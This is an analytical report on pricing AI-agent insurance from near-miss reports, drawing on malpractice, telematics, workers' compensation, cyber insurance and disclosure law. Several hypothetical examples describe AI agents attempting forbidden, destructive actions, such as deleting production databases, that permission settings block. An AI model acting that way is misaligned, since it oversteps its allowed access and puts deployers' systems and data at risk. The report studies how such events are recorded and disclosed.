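Greenberg, Haviland and colleagues (2010), in *Is Better Patient Safety Associated with Less Malpractice Activity?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared safety in Californian hospitals with malpractice claims from 2001 to 2005. They took safety events from administrative data and claims from four of the state's largest malpractice insurers. In counties where adverse events became less frequent, claims also fell.

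California Healthline's *Study Links Fewer Safety Events to Decline in Malpractice Claims* reports that a county with ten fewer safety events in a year could expect 3.7 fewer malpractice claims. The researchers counted 17 types of event. A change in the law is unlikely to explain this link, because California had passed its reforms to discourage malpractice suits decades earlier.

The adverse events were harm to patients, not near misses, so the study shows only that recorded harm and claims rise and fall together. The study also compares counties, and another change within a county could have affected both recorded harm and claims.

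*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* examines the incident reports, including near misses, that staff file in English hospitals. Hospitals with more reports overall had fewer litigation claims, while those with more reports of actual harm had more. According to the study, frequent reporting may reflect a stronger safety culture, and staff may be more likely to report harm when they expect the patient to sue.

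An insurer that charged English hospitals for every report would therefore have charged the most to hospitals that tended to have the fewest claims.

### Who decides what gets recorded

The Californian events came from administrative records, whereas the English reports depended on staff choosing to file them. Like the Californian study, the motor studies used data that did not depend on voluntary reporting. Zhang and colleagues point out that a telematics device records every event while it is active, whereas drivers may not report small accidents in order to protect a discount. Drivers can lower their bills by braking more gently, but not by failing to report hard braking.

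The evidence that event counts can predict claims therefore comes mostly from settings where customers don't choose which events to disclose. It supports charging for events that an AI system logs automatically and sends to the insurer, but gives little support to charging for near misses that a deployer chooses to report. The English data suggest that charging for reported near misses could penalise safer customers.

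Even with sensors, customers decide whether to accept monitoring. Guillen and colleagues describe a 2016 trial intended to track 5,000 drivers through their smartphones in return for a 20% discount. Only 243 took part, and their driving style showed no clear link to their claims costs.

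## What happens to reporting when a report costs money

A company that runs AI agents can usually choose what its insurer sees, unlike a driver with a telematics device. In an invented example, a company pays $200,000 a year for $5 million of cover. Its agents produce four precursors a year, and the insurer adds 5% to the premium, or $10,000, for each one the company reports, so reporting all four costs $40,000.

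Concealment also has a cost, because an insurer that discovers it may refuse to pay a claim. Suppose the insurer would search the logs only after a claim for the full $5 million, and the chance of such a claim is 0.5% a year. Even if the search were certain to expose the concealment and void the cover, concealment would cost the deployer an average of only 0.005 × $5 million, or $25,000 a year, which is $15,000 less than reporting would cost.

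Reporting pays only if the surcharge per precursor is below $6,250 ($25,000 ÷ 4). If the insurer has a 50% chance of discovering the concealment, the limit falls to $3,125.

### Advice and discounts

A deployer may also gain something by reporting. In general, it does better to report if

n × s < q × p × L + A + D

Here n is the number of precursors, s the surcharge for each, q the chance that the insurer would discover the concealment after a claim, p the yearly chance of a full-limit claim and L the limit. A is the value of any lessons the deployer gets by reporting, and D is a discount for customers that report.

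A deployer can study its own precursors without telling anyone, so A includes only what the insurer adds, such as a fix that another customer has already found. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $20 million, as in earlier examples, so the deployer would bear $15 million. A fix that cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4% saves the deployer 0.001 × $15 million, or $15,000 a year. A 5% discount adds $10,000.

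| What the deployer gains by reporting | Highest surcharge at which reporting pays, if discovery is certain | The same, if discovery has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Secure cover | $6,250 | $3,125 |
| Secure cover and advice | $10,000 | $6,875 |
| Secure cover, advice and discount | $12,500 | $9,375 |

At the actual surcharge of $10,000, the deployer reports only if it gets all three benefits and expects the insurer to find out.

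The surcharge isn't excessive, however. If every catastrophe starts with one of these precursors, the four represent $25,000 of expected claims, or $6,250 each. Expenses, profit and margin take 35% of the premium, so an insurer that fully trusted the count would charge about $9,600 per precursor. If it gave the customer's own record a weight of one third, as in the gamma-Poisson example, it would charge about $3,200. At that surcharge, reporting would pay even without advice or a discount if the chance of discovery were above 51%.

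Some real surcharges are larger. In workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, Neuhauser (2012) estimated that one $10,000 claim in the previous three years raised an employer's premium by about 15.6% if the insurer used experience rating. Without experience rating, the increase was about 0.5%.

The calculation also assumes the deployer is indifferent to risk. A firm that would go bankrupt if its insurer refused a $5 million claim has more to lose. It would report at the $10,000 surcharge, even without advice or a discount, if it valued secure cover at more than 1.6 times the expected payout. But the manager who decides may care more about this year's budget than about a 0.5% chance of refusal.

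There is little evidence on whether discounts change reporting. From 2009, employers in South Australia who lodged an injury claim within two working days recovered some of the wages they would otherwise have had to cover. *Effectiveness of employer financial incentives in reducing time to report worker injury* (Lane, Gray and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1.47 million Australian claims from before and after such changes. Workers in South Australia reported injuries 4.7 days sooner, but employers, whom the rebate was meant to influence, were not significantly faster. The typical employer had already taken only two days, and other parts of the law changed around the same time. In Tasmania, which penalised late employers instead, reports arrived 5.4 days sooner but insurers took 4.6 days longer to decide. The data covered only accepted claims, so they could not show whether either scheme led people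 to report injuries that would otherwise have gone unreported.

### Why silence could give a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately made an argument suggesting that an insurer need not worry about concealment. Suppose deployers have between zero and four precursors a year, with each number equally common, and the insurer charges $10,000 for each precursor it expects. A deployer can show the insurer its complete logs or stay silent.

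If everyone stayed silent, the insurer would charge everyone for the average of two precursors, or $20,000. Deployers with zero or one would open their logs to pay less. The silent deployers would then average three precursors and pay $30,000, so those with two would open their logs as well. The rest would average 3.5 and pay $35,000, so those with three would do the same. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, ends with only the deployers with four precursors staying silent, so the insurer can tell how many they had.

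The argument requires that a deployer can prove, at little cost, how many precursors it had. Ordinary incident reports don't allow this, because a deployer that files one report proves only that it had at least one precursor.

For unravelling to be complete, the insurer must also know that the deployer has a number to disclose. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops partway if some firms have no information. Suppose half of all deployers do not monitor their agents. They also average two precursors a year, but they don't know it, and the insurer can't tell them apart from firms that are hiding their numbers.

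Deployers that monitor and find two or fewer precursors still show the insurer their logs. Those that find three or four now stay silent, because the insurer cannot tell them from firms that did not monitor and charges every silent firm about $24,300, based on an average of 2.43 precursors. A deployer with four precursors saves $15,700 by staying silent. Firms that did not monitor pay about $4,300 more than their average risk justifies.

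### Firms that choose not to look

Whether a firm monitors depends on what it is required to do with the results. In the example above, a deployer that monitors can show its insurer the logs only in good years. It pays about $15,700 a year on average, compared with $24,300 for a deployer that never monitors, so monitoring is worth up to $8,600 a year in lower premiums.

If deployers have to disclose whatever they find, and all of them obey, the insurer can infer only that a silent firm did not look, so it charges silent firms $20,000. A deployer that monitors also pays $20,000 on average, so monitoring no longer lowers its average premium. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument in 1985 about sellers who can test the quality of their products, and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a duty to disclose can weaken the incentive to gather information.

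A surcharge on reported precursors weakens that incentive further, because a firm that reports none pays no surcharge. In the earlier example of the deployer with $5 million of cover, leaving out the advice and the discount, monitoring might cost $15,000 a year and, by catching problems early, lower the chance of the $20 million catastrophe from 0.7% to 0.5%. The deployer would bear $15 million of that loss, so monitoring would reduce its expected loss by $30,000 a year.

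| Deployer's choice | Cost of monitoring | Surcharges | Expected cost of a refused claim | Uninsured losses avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor and report | −$15,000 | −$40,000 | 0 | +$30,000 | −$25,000 |
| Monitor and conceal | −$15,000 | 0 | −$25,000 | +$30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Monitor and report, with no surcharge | −$15,000 | 0 | 0 | +$30,000 | +$15,000 |

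Because of the surcharge, the deployer spends least by not monitoring. If there were no surcharge, the deployer would monitor, and the insurer would save $10,000 a year in expected claims.

Firms also monitor agents to keep their services running, so few would stop monitoring altogether. They could more easily delete logs sooner or stop recording commands that a permission setting blocks. An insurer might struggle to tell either change from ordinary cost-cutting.

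### Drivers who pay for their own repairs

Some drivers have long hidden losses from their motor insurers. In a *bonus-malus system*, drivers move to cheaper premium classes if they make no claims and to more expensive ones if they do. Some therefore pay for small repairs themselves to protect their discount, a behavior actuaries call *bonus hunger*.

*To report or not to report* (2026) models a system with two premium levels. A claim moves the driver to the higher level, and a set period without claims moves the driver back. Suppose the higher level costs €200 more a year and the period is three years. A driver at the lower level who claims will pay €600 extra, so paying for any repair below that amount is cheaper than claiming.

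For a driver already at the higher level, the decision to claim depends on how much of the three years has passed. If a new claim restarts the three years, it costs the driver about €583 after 35 months, but only about €17 after one month. The same driver might claim for a dent in one month but not in another, so the number of claims can change even though the driving has not.

Hidden losses are hard to measure because the insurer has no record of them. *To report or not to report* criticises an earlier model in which a driver moves to a better class as soon as they leave a loss unreported, which would require the insurer to know about the loss. Telematics data can partly reveal hidden losses. In the Italian data described earlier, black boxes recorded many crashes that led to no claim. Bonus hunger may explain some of these, but others may have caused no damage.

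*Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (2026) cites work on strategic underreporting going back to 1974, but notes that the existing models include only one insurer. It adds a second insurer that competes on price. Competition also matters for AI insurance, because an insurer that charges customers more when they report precursors could lose the most honest ones to a rival that doesn't ask about precursors.

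Near misses are even easier to hide than dents. A driver who doesn't report a dent has to pay for the repair, which isn't worth doing once the repair costs more than the no-claims discount saves. A near miss leaves the deployer with no damage to pay for, so even a small surcharge for reporting it can make hiding it worthwhile.

### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

Workers' compensation provides better evidence, because researchers can ask injured workers whether they filed a claim and can compare minor injuries with serious ones, which are harder to hide. Insurers use experience rating to encourage employers to prevent injuries, but employers can also lower their premiums by discouraging claims.

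In June 1997 the Finnish farmers' accident insurance introduced a no-claims bonus that took 10% off the premium for each year without a claim, up to 50% (Rautiainen, Saarimaki and colleagues, 2001, *Insurance Premium Bonus as a Preventive Measure in Agriculture in Finland*). *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers' Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland* (Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues, 2005) tracked monthly claims at seven levels of severity, measured by days of disability, to find out whether farmers had fewer injuries or just reported fewer.

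Claims fell for injuries at every level up to 29 days of disability but, according to the review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, not for injuries with 30 or more days. The review takes this as a sign that the bonus affected reporting more clearly than safety. Rautiainen and colleagues agree that underreporting contributed, but they think the bonus may also have prevented some injuries. A claim for lost working time was worth more than the discount, so farmers had no financial reason to hide injuries that kept them from working. Underreporting should also have been most common for injuries with no lost days, but claims for those injuries did not fall the most.

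The most serious injuries didn't decline, but that doesn't rule out prevention either. The research on Heinrich's triangle showed that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones, so farmers might have prevented only the minor ones.

The evidence for a real safety effect is stronger in California. An employer's rating compares its claims with the average for similar employers, and a rating above 100% usually raises the premium. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study for the state's insurance rating bureau, compared 14,757 employers whose rating had risen from below 100% to above it with 226,177 others. The first group's ratings had risen an average of 34 percentage points.

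Employers usually get a worse rating after an unusually bad year, so their claims would tend to fall afterwards anyway. Among these employers, claims dropped from 200 to 121 per $100 million of payroll before the new rating took effect. The researchers excluded that drop by measuring changes from the lower figure. Claim frequency then fell 3% more than in the comparison group in the first year and 8% more by the third. For claims involving lost working time, the difference reached 11% by the third year.

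The study's key findings also include a 17% larger fall for employers that received their first rating. That result was not statistically significant, because few of these employers had any claims.

Zhang and colleagues did not examine claim suppression in depth, but they argue that it is unlikely to explain the results because lost-time claims, which are harder for employers to suppress, fell even more. The fall was largest among construction firms, at 15% by the third year. A high rating can disqualify these firms from bidding on some projects, which gives them an extra reason both to prevent injuries and to hide them.

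Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, also found moderate evidence that introducing experience rating is associated with fewer injuries, and that stronger versions are associated with fewer and less severe injuries. Neuhauser estimated that extending it to smaller employers would reduce their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%, and called this "a safety effect, not a reporting effect".

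Mansfield (2012) observes that economists often leave open whether a fall in claims comes from safer work or from suppressed claims. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* followed 21,558 firms in Ontario and found that claim rates fell after the province strengthened experience rating in 2004, but the changes followed long-term trends, which complicates a before-and-after comparison.

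Surveying workers measures unclaimed injuries more directly. Saunders, Cardoso and O'Grady (2020), in *Estimates of the Nature and Extent of Claim Suppression*, surveyed 699 people in British Columbia who said they had suffered a work-related injury or illness in the past three years. Among those who lost at least two days of work, 53.7% did not claim compensation. This casts some doubt on the Californian argument that lost-time injuries are hard to hide, although some workers may not have been entitled to compensation.

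Most workers who didn't claim had reasons other than pressure from their employers. Of the workers who lost two or more days, 40.1% didn't know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply, and 35.9% thought claiming was not worth the time. Only 14.3% mentioned pressure not to claim, including from colleagues. Saunders and colleagues estimate that employers suppressed or tried to suppress claims in 3.7% to 13.0% of the whole sample, probably towards the lower end. The upper figure includes workers who claimed despite the pressure.

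Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of the province's compensation appeal tribunal, concluded that companies routinely suppress claims, although this is illegal, and that enforcement is "virtually non-existent" (MacLeod, 2025). He wants to phase out experience rating, according to The Safety Mag's *'Moral crisis'*. The survey supports his view that suppression happens, but by its estimates, many more claims are missing because workers lack information.

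An employer can also report an injury but make it sound less serious. Saunders and colleagues found that 4.1% to 12.1% of accepted claims recorded as no-lost-time showed signs that the worker had lost time. Employers may believe that no-lost-time claims do less harm to their rating. An AI deployer could similarly report a blocked deletion but describe the production database as a test copy.

The survey also suggests that bonuses for a clean record can discourage staff from reporting. Among employers whom workers described as suppressing claims, 40.7% had incentive schemes for accident-free work, compared with 6.4% of the others. A deployer that rewards its engineers for a quarter without incidents might get fewer reports even if its insurer charges nothing for them.

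These findings probably understate the problem for AI near misses. An injured worker knows about the injury, may need the money and can file a claim without the employer's help. When a permission setting stops an AI system from deleting something, nobody outside the company may know about it, and nobody is seeking compensation.

### A clean record from weak monitoring

Few or no reports can therefore mean that a deployer is safe, is hiding precursors or isn't looking for them. Rosanes (2026) gives the same warning about cyber insurance in *Why a clean incident history is a poor proxy for cyber readiness*, arguing that a clean record may reflect a firm's monitoring more than its security.

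A test by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, illustrates the difference. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the agency's testers attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time, using the same methods. At both, they took over the whole Windows network and reached the systems each organisation considered most sensitive. Staff at one organisation disconnected infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

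If these had been real attacks, the first organisation would have had a serious incident to report to its insurer. The second would have had nothing to report until the damage appeared, and an underwriter might have offered it the lower premium.

The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose a careful deployer has four precursors a year and detects and reports all of them. A careless one has twelve, notices two and reports one. If the surcharge is $10,000 per reported precursor, the careful deployer pays $40,000 and the careless one pays $10,000, although it has three times as many precursors. If the surcharge applied to every precursor that occurred, the careless deployer would pay $120,000.

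As in aviation, the number of reports can also rise while the danger falls. If the careless deployer installs better monitoring, cuts its precursors from twelve to eight and reports all eight, its surcharge rises from $10,000 to $80,000.

Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers used to depend on customers' answers to long annual questionnaires, but now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses, partly through partnerships with cloud providers. A scan might find an exposed server, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that an agent had tried to delete a database. The insurer would need the agent's logs to see that.

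An insurer could also ignore precursors and set premiums by company size, sector and scale of deployment, which Trout says have worked well enough to keep cyber insurance profitable overall. Deployers would then have no reason to hide precursors from the insurer or avoid looking for them. But premiums would no longer reward a careful deployer for having fewer precursors than a careless one of the same size, sector and scale.

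## Legal and contractual reasons to disclose or stay silent

Insurance law already requires customers to tell insurers some things, and the fear of lawsuits gives them reasons to write down as little as possible. The examples in the previous section left out these pressures and treated reporting as a free choice.

### Fair presentation in the UK

Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys a policy. It has to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to warn a prudent insurer to ask more questions. A circumstance is *material* if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision on whether to take the risk and on what terms.

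Some AI near misses would probably meet that test. If an insurer learned that a customer's agent had tried to delete a production database six times in a year, it would want a higher premium or tighter permissions. One blocked command in a million tasks would hardly matter. The Act also presumes that insurers know what an insurer in their line of business would reasonably be expected to know. A deployer therefore arguably doesn't have to disclose that its agents sometimes attempt forbidden actions, unless they do so unusually often.

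Under another exception, the customer need not disclose anything that diminishes the risk unless the insurer asks. A deployer could argue that this covers a record of 20 blocked commands out of 20, because the record proves that its permission setting works. The deployer would be wrong, since those 20 blocks more than doubled the number of commands expected to get through in the earlier aviation-inspired example. But to show this, the insurer would have to explain the statistics to a court.

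The Act treats a company as knowing whatever its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. The company also ought to know what a reasonable search would reveal, including information that other people hold. That covers an engineer's logs and perhaps the AI developer's records. The company can't just hand over millions of log entries, because its disclosure must be reasonably clear and accessible. A manager who suspects a problem and deliberately avoids checking counts as knowing about it. But if the company never recorded blocked commands and nobody suspected a problem, a search won't reveal them.

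The penalty depends on the customer's honesty and on what the insurer would have done if fully informed. If the insurer proves that the customer hid something deliberately or recklessly, it can void the policy and keep the premium. Sampson's *The Insurance Act 2015* describes the remedies for honest omissions as proportionate. For example, if a deployer paid $200,000 and a fully informed insurer would have charged $240,000 on otherwise identical terms, the insurer pays five sixths of any claim, or about $4.2 million on a $5 million claim.

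The duty to disclose applies when a firm buys, renews or changes a policy. A near miss in the first month of a policy may therefore not reach the insurer for another eleven months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

### American law and the question on the form

In the United States, the rules differ by state. California's insurance code, as reproduced in Justia's *2010 California Code*, requires each party to an insurance contract to communicate the material facts that it knows and the other cannot find out. The insurer can *rescind* the policy, or cancel it as though it had never existed, even if the concealment was unintentional.

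Illinois law is narrower. Under the *Misrepresentations and false warranties* section of its code, an insurer can rescind a policy over a false statement only if the statement appears in the policy or the written application. The customer must also have intended to deceive, or the statement must have materially affected the risk or the insurer's acceptance of it. An Illinois insurer that never asks about near misses will therefore struggle to rescind over a customer's silence about them. If it does ask, it can rescind over an honest but material mistake, because the statute does not require intent, as a federal appeals court noted in a life-insurance decision published by FindLaw.

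Illinois courts have also considered when an omission is material. According to Midpage, a legal research site, the insurer Direct Auto tried to rescind a driver's policy because he had not mentioned another vehicle in his household. Direct Auto would have charged him $477 more had it known about the vehicle. An appeal court ruled that the higher premium did not justify rescission without evidence that the omission increased the risk or that the driver meant to deceive.

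By that reasoning, an AI insurer in Illinois might have to show that the near misses a customer left out made a loss more likely. An insurer that raises premiums because of precursors, without evidence that they predict claims, could lose such a dispute. In the UK, an insurer can reduce the payment by proving that it would have charged a higher premium.

Insurers can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking specific questions. A California appeal court, quoted by Alexi, said that a specific question on an application is usually enough to make the answer material. Similarly, the official notes to Britain's Insurance Act 2015 recognise that an insurer may need to ask questions to get the information it needs.

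### A false answer about login security

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, suffered a ransomware attack in May 2022, apparently its second in two years. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), ICS reported the attack to its cyber insurer, Travelers, which refused to pay and sued on July 6 to void the $1 million policy.

The dispute was about *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* explains that the application asked whether ICS required it "for administrative or privileged access", and ICS answered yes. After the attack, Travelers concluded that ICS had not protected its servers this way, either when it applied or when the attackers got in. Taft thought Travelers might have trouble proving its case, but no court had to decide.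 Insurance Journal (2022) reports that by August 26 the two sides had agreed that the policy was void from the start and would cover no past, present or future claims.

ICS answered a yes-or-no question about one safeguard, and an investigator could check the answer after the attack, but questions about AI are vaguer. Sellers writes in *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that British cyber insurers have no standard question about customers' use of AI, although they are starting to ask. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* warns that some forms don't say what period they cover or whether other companies' AI services count, and that accurate answers can go out of date quickly. According to CSIS, the insurer Beazley now asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

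A question such as "Have you had any AI incidents?" would be close to useless for pricing. One deployer would count every blocked command and another only its losses, and the insurer might call either answer false after a claim. The insurer would learn more by asking how many times in the past twelve months the deployer's agents sent a command to delete production data, and what stopped each command.

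### Notice of circumstances

Insurance customers already have one contractual reason to report trouble early. Professional liability policies, directors' liability policies and the liability parts of cyber policies are mostly *claims-made*, which means they pay for claims brought during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. Many include a *notice-of-circumstances* clause. If the customer reports an event that may lead to a claim, the insurer treats any later claim from that event as if it had been made in the year of the report.

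Suppose that in October an accountancy firm's AI agent puts a wrong figure in 300 tax returns. The firm notices the error in November and reports it to its insurer before any client complains. Its policy expires at the end of December. In March the tax authority fines the clients, and they sue the firm. The old policy covers these claims, even if the new one excludes AI. Reporting before renewal becomes more valuable as more insurers add AI exclusions, because it preserves whatever cover the old wording gave, including silent cover.

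A customer who keeps quiet about a known problem risks having no cover for it. A new policy usually excludes claims from problems the customer knew about before it began, and the old policy has expired by the time the claim is made, so neither pays. An omission on the renewal form can be worse, because the insurer may try to rescind the whole policy. Hinshaw's *Misrepresentation in Renewal Application Voids Professional Liability Policy* describes an Illinois law firm that renewed its cover less than three months after a client allegedly confronted one of its partners for not telling him that a court had dismissed a case. The renewal application didn't mention this. The firm's other partner reported the matter as soon as he received a letter from the client's new attorney, but the insurer sued to rescind the policy. Clausen Miller's *Misrepresentation, Rescission Rights And An Innocent Insured*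 reports that the Illinois Supreme Court sided with the insurer, so the innocent partner lost his cover too.

The clause covers less than an AI insurer would like, because it applies only when someone might make a claim. The 300 wrong tax returns qualify, but a blocked deletion normally doesn't, and neither does a backup that has stopped working. The clause therefore mostly produces reports of errors whose harm has not surfaced yet. General liability policies have a similar limit, since their standard wording requires customers to report an accident only when it "may result in a claim" (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*).

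Insurers also typically want details of what happened, when, who might claim and why. Some policies accept notice only if a claim is likely, while others accept it if a claim is possible. If a deployer tries to protect itself by sending a list of everything its agents got wrong that year, the insurer may reject the notice as too vague.

At renewal, the insurer normally excludes the reported event from the new policy, since the old one covers it. It may also raise the premium or the deductible, ask what the customer has fixed, or exclude the whole activity. The accountancy firm could secure cover for 300 returns but lose it for every return its agent prepares afterwards. All claims from the event also count against a single year's limit.

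These notices are useful for pricing because customers write them before anyone knows the outcome. If an insurer had received 400 notices about AI errors and 20 had become claims, it could estimate a conditional loss probability of 5% without relying on expert judgement. Customers send notices when they expect trouble, so the figure would be too high for near misses in general. It would also leave out any claims that had yet to arise from those notices.

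### Who else might read the report

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. Suppose a permission setting stops a company's AI agent from deleting a database, but a year later the same kind of deletion succeeds and a customer sues. Reports of the first attempt would show that the company knew what its agent could do, and the customer's lawyers would use them to argue that the harm was foreseeable. Without the reports, they would need other evidence.

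Regulators may ask for the reports as well. One lawyer interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues said that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, often requests anything a company has given to another agency. If a listed company has told investors that its AI controls work well, shareholders could sue over internal records that suggest otherwise.

A deployer with silent cover could also lose it by reporting, because a detailed account of a near miss might draw the insurer's attention to AI and prompt an exclusion at renewal. As a precedent from cyber insurance, CSIS recounts that in 2020 Lloyd's began requiring its insurers, initially for one group of policies, to state whether each policy covered cyber losses, and that this led to some new exclusions. In July 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary drafts the standard American forms, confirmed that it was considering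 exclusions for AI agents.

An exclusion filed by W.R. Berkley bars claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. If a customer whose policy has this exclusion reports a circumstance and names the AI agent that caused it, the report may give the insurer grounds to refuse the claim.

### Breach investigations without a report

The clearest evidence of how these fears affect written records comes from cybersecurity. Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, in video calls of 30 to 60 minutes. They took notes because early participants were uncomfortable being recorded, and later sent their findings to all participants for correction.

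When a company discovers a breach, its cyber insurer often sends it straight to a law firm, which hires the investigators. This arrangement is meant to make the investigation *privileged*, so that opponents can't obtain its findings through discovery. American courts protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice and documents prepared for expected litigation. They give much less protection to documents that a company would have produced anyway for business reasons.

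In 2019 a hacker stole the data of 100 million Capital One customers. The bank's law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant, which wrote a detailed report on what had gone wrong. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it. The judge found the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the lawsuit. Mandiant had been under contract before the breach, and the bank had shared the report with technical staff and managers.

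Many lawyers responded by asking for no report at all. All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage one, and about half said they routinely told investigators not to write one. One lawyer said that about 75% of their cases produced a written report before the ruling, and at most 25% did afterward. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases.

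Lawyers shape the reports that do get written. One lawyer allowed "no adjectives, no adverbs". Another didn't want a list of nine recommended fixes in writing, in case the client made only three and one of the other six would have prevented the next attack. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the victim had good security. As a result, the written record leaves out many of the failures that an insurer could learn the most from.

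Insurers almost never receive a written report of an investigation, even when they pay for it. They usually get a phone call with a lawyer, which one insurer compared to the children's game of telephone. A broker described lawyers who showed slides but would not let insurers photograph them. The lawyers say they worry that sharing a document with an insurer could end its legal privilege. Courts often allow sharing without loss of privilege when a liability insurer is defending a customer, but when the study came out, no court had directly decided the question for cyber insurance. Some lawyers also admitted they feared the insurer would deny the claim or raise the premium.

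Insurers mostly accept this, partly because they would have to pay if a plaintiff used the report to win. They also fear losing customers to less demanding competitors. One insurer tried holding discussions after paying a claim, when the customer no longer had to fear a refusal. Customers and lawyers still held back, even though the insurer sometimes declined to renew the policy as a result. Refusing to pay until it got the report worked better for one foreign insurer.

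Interviews can show how a practice works but not how common it is across the market. The sample also overrepresented law firms that insurers recommend, which were the most eager to avoid reports. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some of these firms exaggerate the danger because privilege brings them business.

The study's findings on security checks done before a breach may be more relevant to near misses. Courts rarely treat these checks as privileged, yet most interviewees thought companies kept doing them because the benefit outweighed the legal risk. Fear of lawsuits mainly affected how the results were worded. One lawyer asked the testers to leave an assessment full of red warnings as a draft. Near-miss records also come from everyday operations, so a deployer will probably keep some, but an insurer should expect the descriptions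 to be milder than the events.

### Why cyber insurers never built good loss data

Without written findings, insurers can't easily tell which safeguards failed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that this is one reason cyber insurers still lack good evidence about which security measures work. They expect AI insurers to have the same problem.

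In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when a breach exposed their personal data. Victims could then sue, and insurers began selling cover for the legal costs. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 estimate that an average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses and $170,000 in notifications. Insurers could count these breaches because the law made companies report them. Companies kept most other attacks hidden because they feared for their reputations and had no duty to disclose them.

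In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked and give discounts for them. The market grew, but most insurers kept setting premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, in which they might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication but not whether some of its old accounts lacked it. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

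Even complete claims data might not have predicted that surge, because attackers change their methods. Failed attacks could have given an earlier warning, but companies had even less reason to disclose them. In 2022, twenty years after California's law, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think regulators should not wait that long with AI.

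They are probably too pessimistic about what insurers can observe today, since they emphasise questionnaires over the continuous scans that Trout describes. Unlike cyberattacks, many AI accidents involve no adversary, so old records might stay useful longer, at least until the developer replaces the model.

### The patient safety privilege

American hospitals also worried that plaintiffs would use honest reports against them. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets a hospital analyse its errors and near misses and send the results to a *patient safety organization*, an outside body listed by the federal health department. With limited exceptions, plaintiffs can't obtain these reports or use them in court, and people who disclose them improperly can face fines. The hospital doesn't need a lawyer to direct the work to get this protection, unlike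 a company that has suffered a cyberattack.

The Act protects the report and the analysis, but not the facts of the incident. Medical records remain open to discovery, as do documents that the hospital keeps for other purposes. Courts have had to decide which documents the Act protects. In 2012 an Illinois appeal court refused to let a state regulator obtain medication-error reports from the pharmacy chain Walgreens. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep. A firm with a duty to report can therefore lose the privilege it would have had for a voluntary report, unless the legislation that creates the duty preserves it.

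Evidence on whether the Act has made patients safer is limited. In a 2019 survey by the health department's inspector general, more than half of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of those found it valuable, and most said its feedback had helped prevent further harm. These are the hospitals' own opinions, and hospitals that join may already have taken safety more seriously.

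The Act also gives malpractice insurers no right to see the protected reports. CSIS would like a similar law for AI incident reports. Such a law could encourage a deployer to investigate a blocked deletion frankly without helping its insurer set a price. The insurer would still need the agent's logs, which a plaintiff could probably obtain too, because companies keep them to run their systems.

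## What is recorded about AI near-misses today

An insurer that can't see a deployer's logs has to rely on what others record about AI failures. Journalists, courts, regulators and AI developers all record some, but few of them look for near misses.

### Public databases

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report. The database accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event" involving an AI system (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). An agent's blocked attempt to delete a production database would therefore qualify, but only if somebody made it public.

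The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, about 49 a month, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). That September, its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed entry number 1,697, about a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The system apparently worked as intended, and the officer misused it. Such a case might matter to the police department's insurer, but it doesn't help estimate how often AI agents fail.

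The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on automation. Its monitor groups news stories about AI into events, with AI-generated summaries, and labels each event an *incident* or a *hazard*. An incident in the OECD's sense requires actual harm, so a near miss can only be a hazard. (The OECD uses that word for events as well as for sources of harm.)

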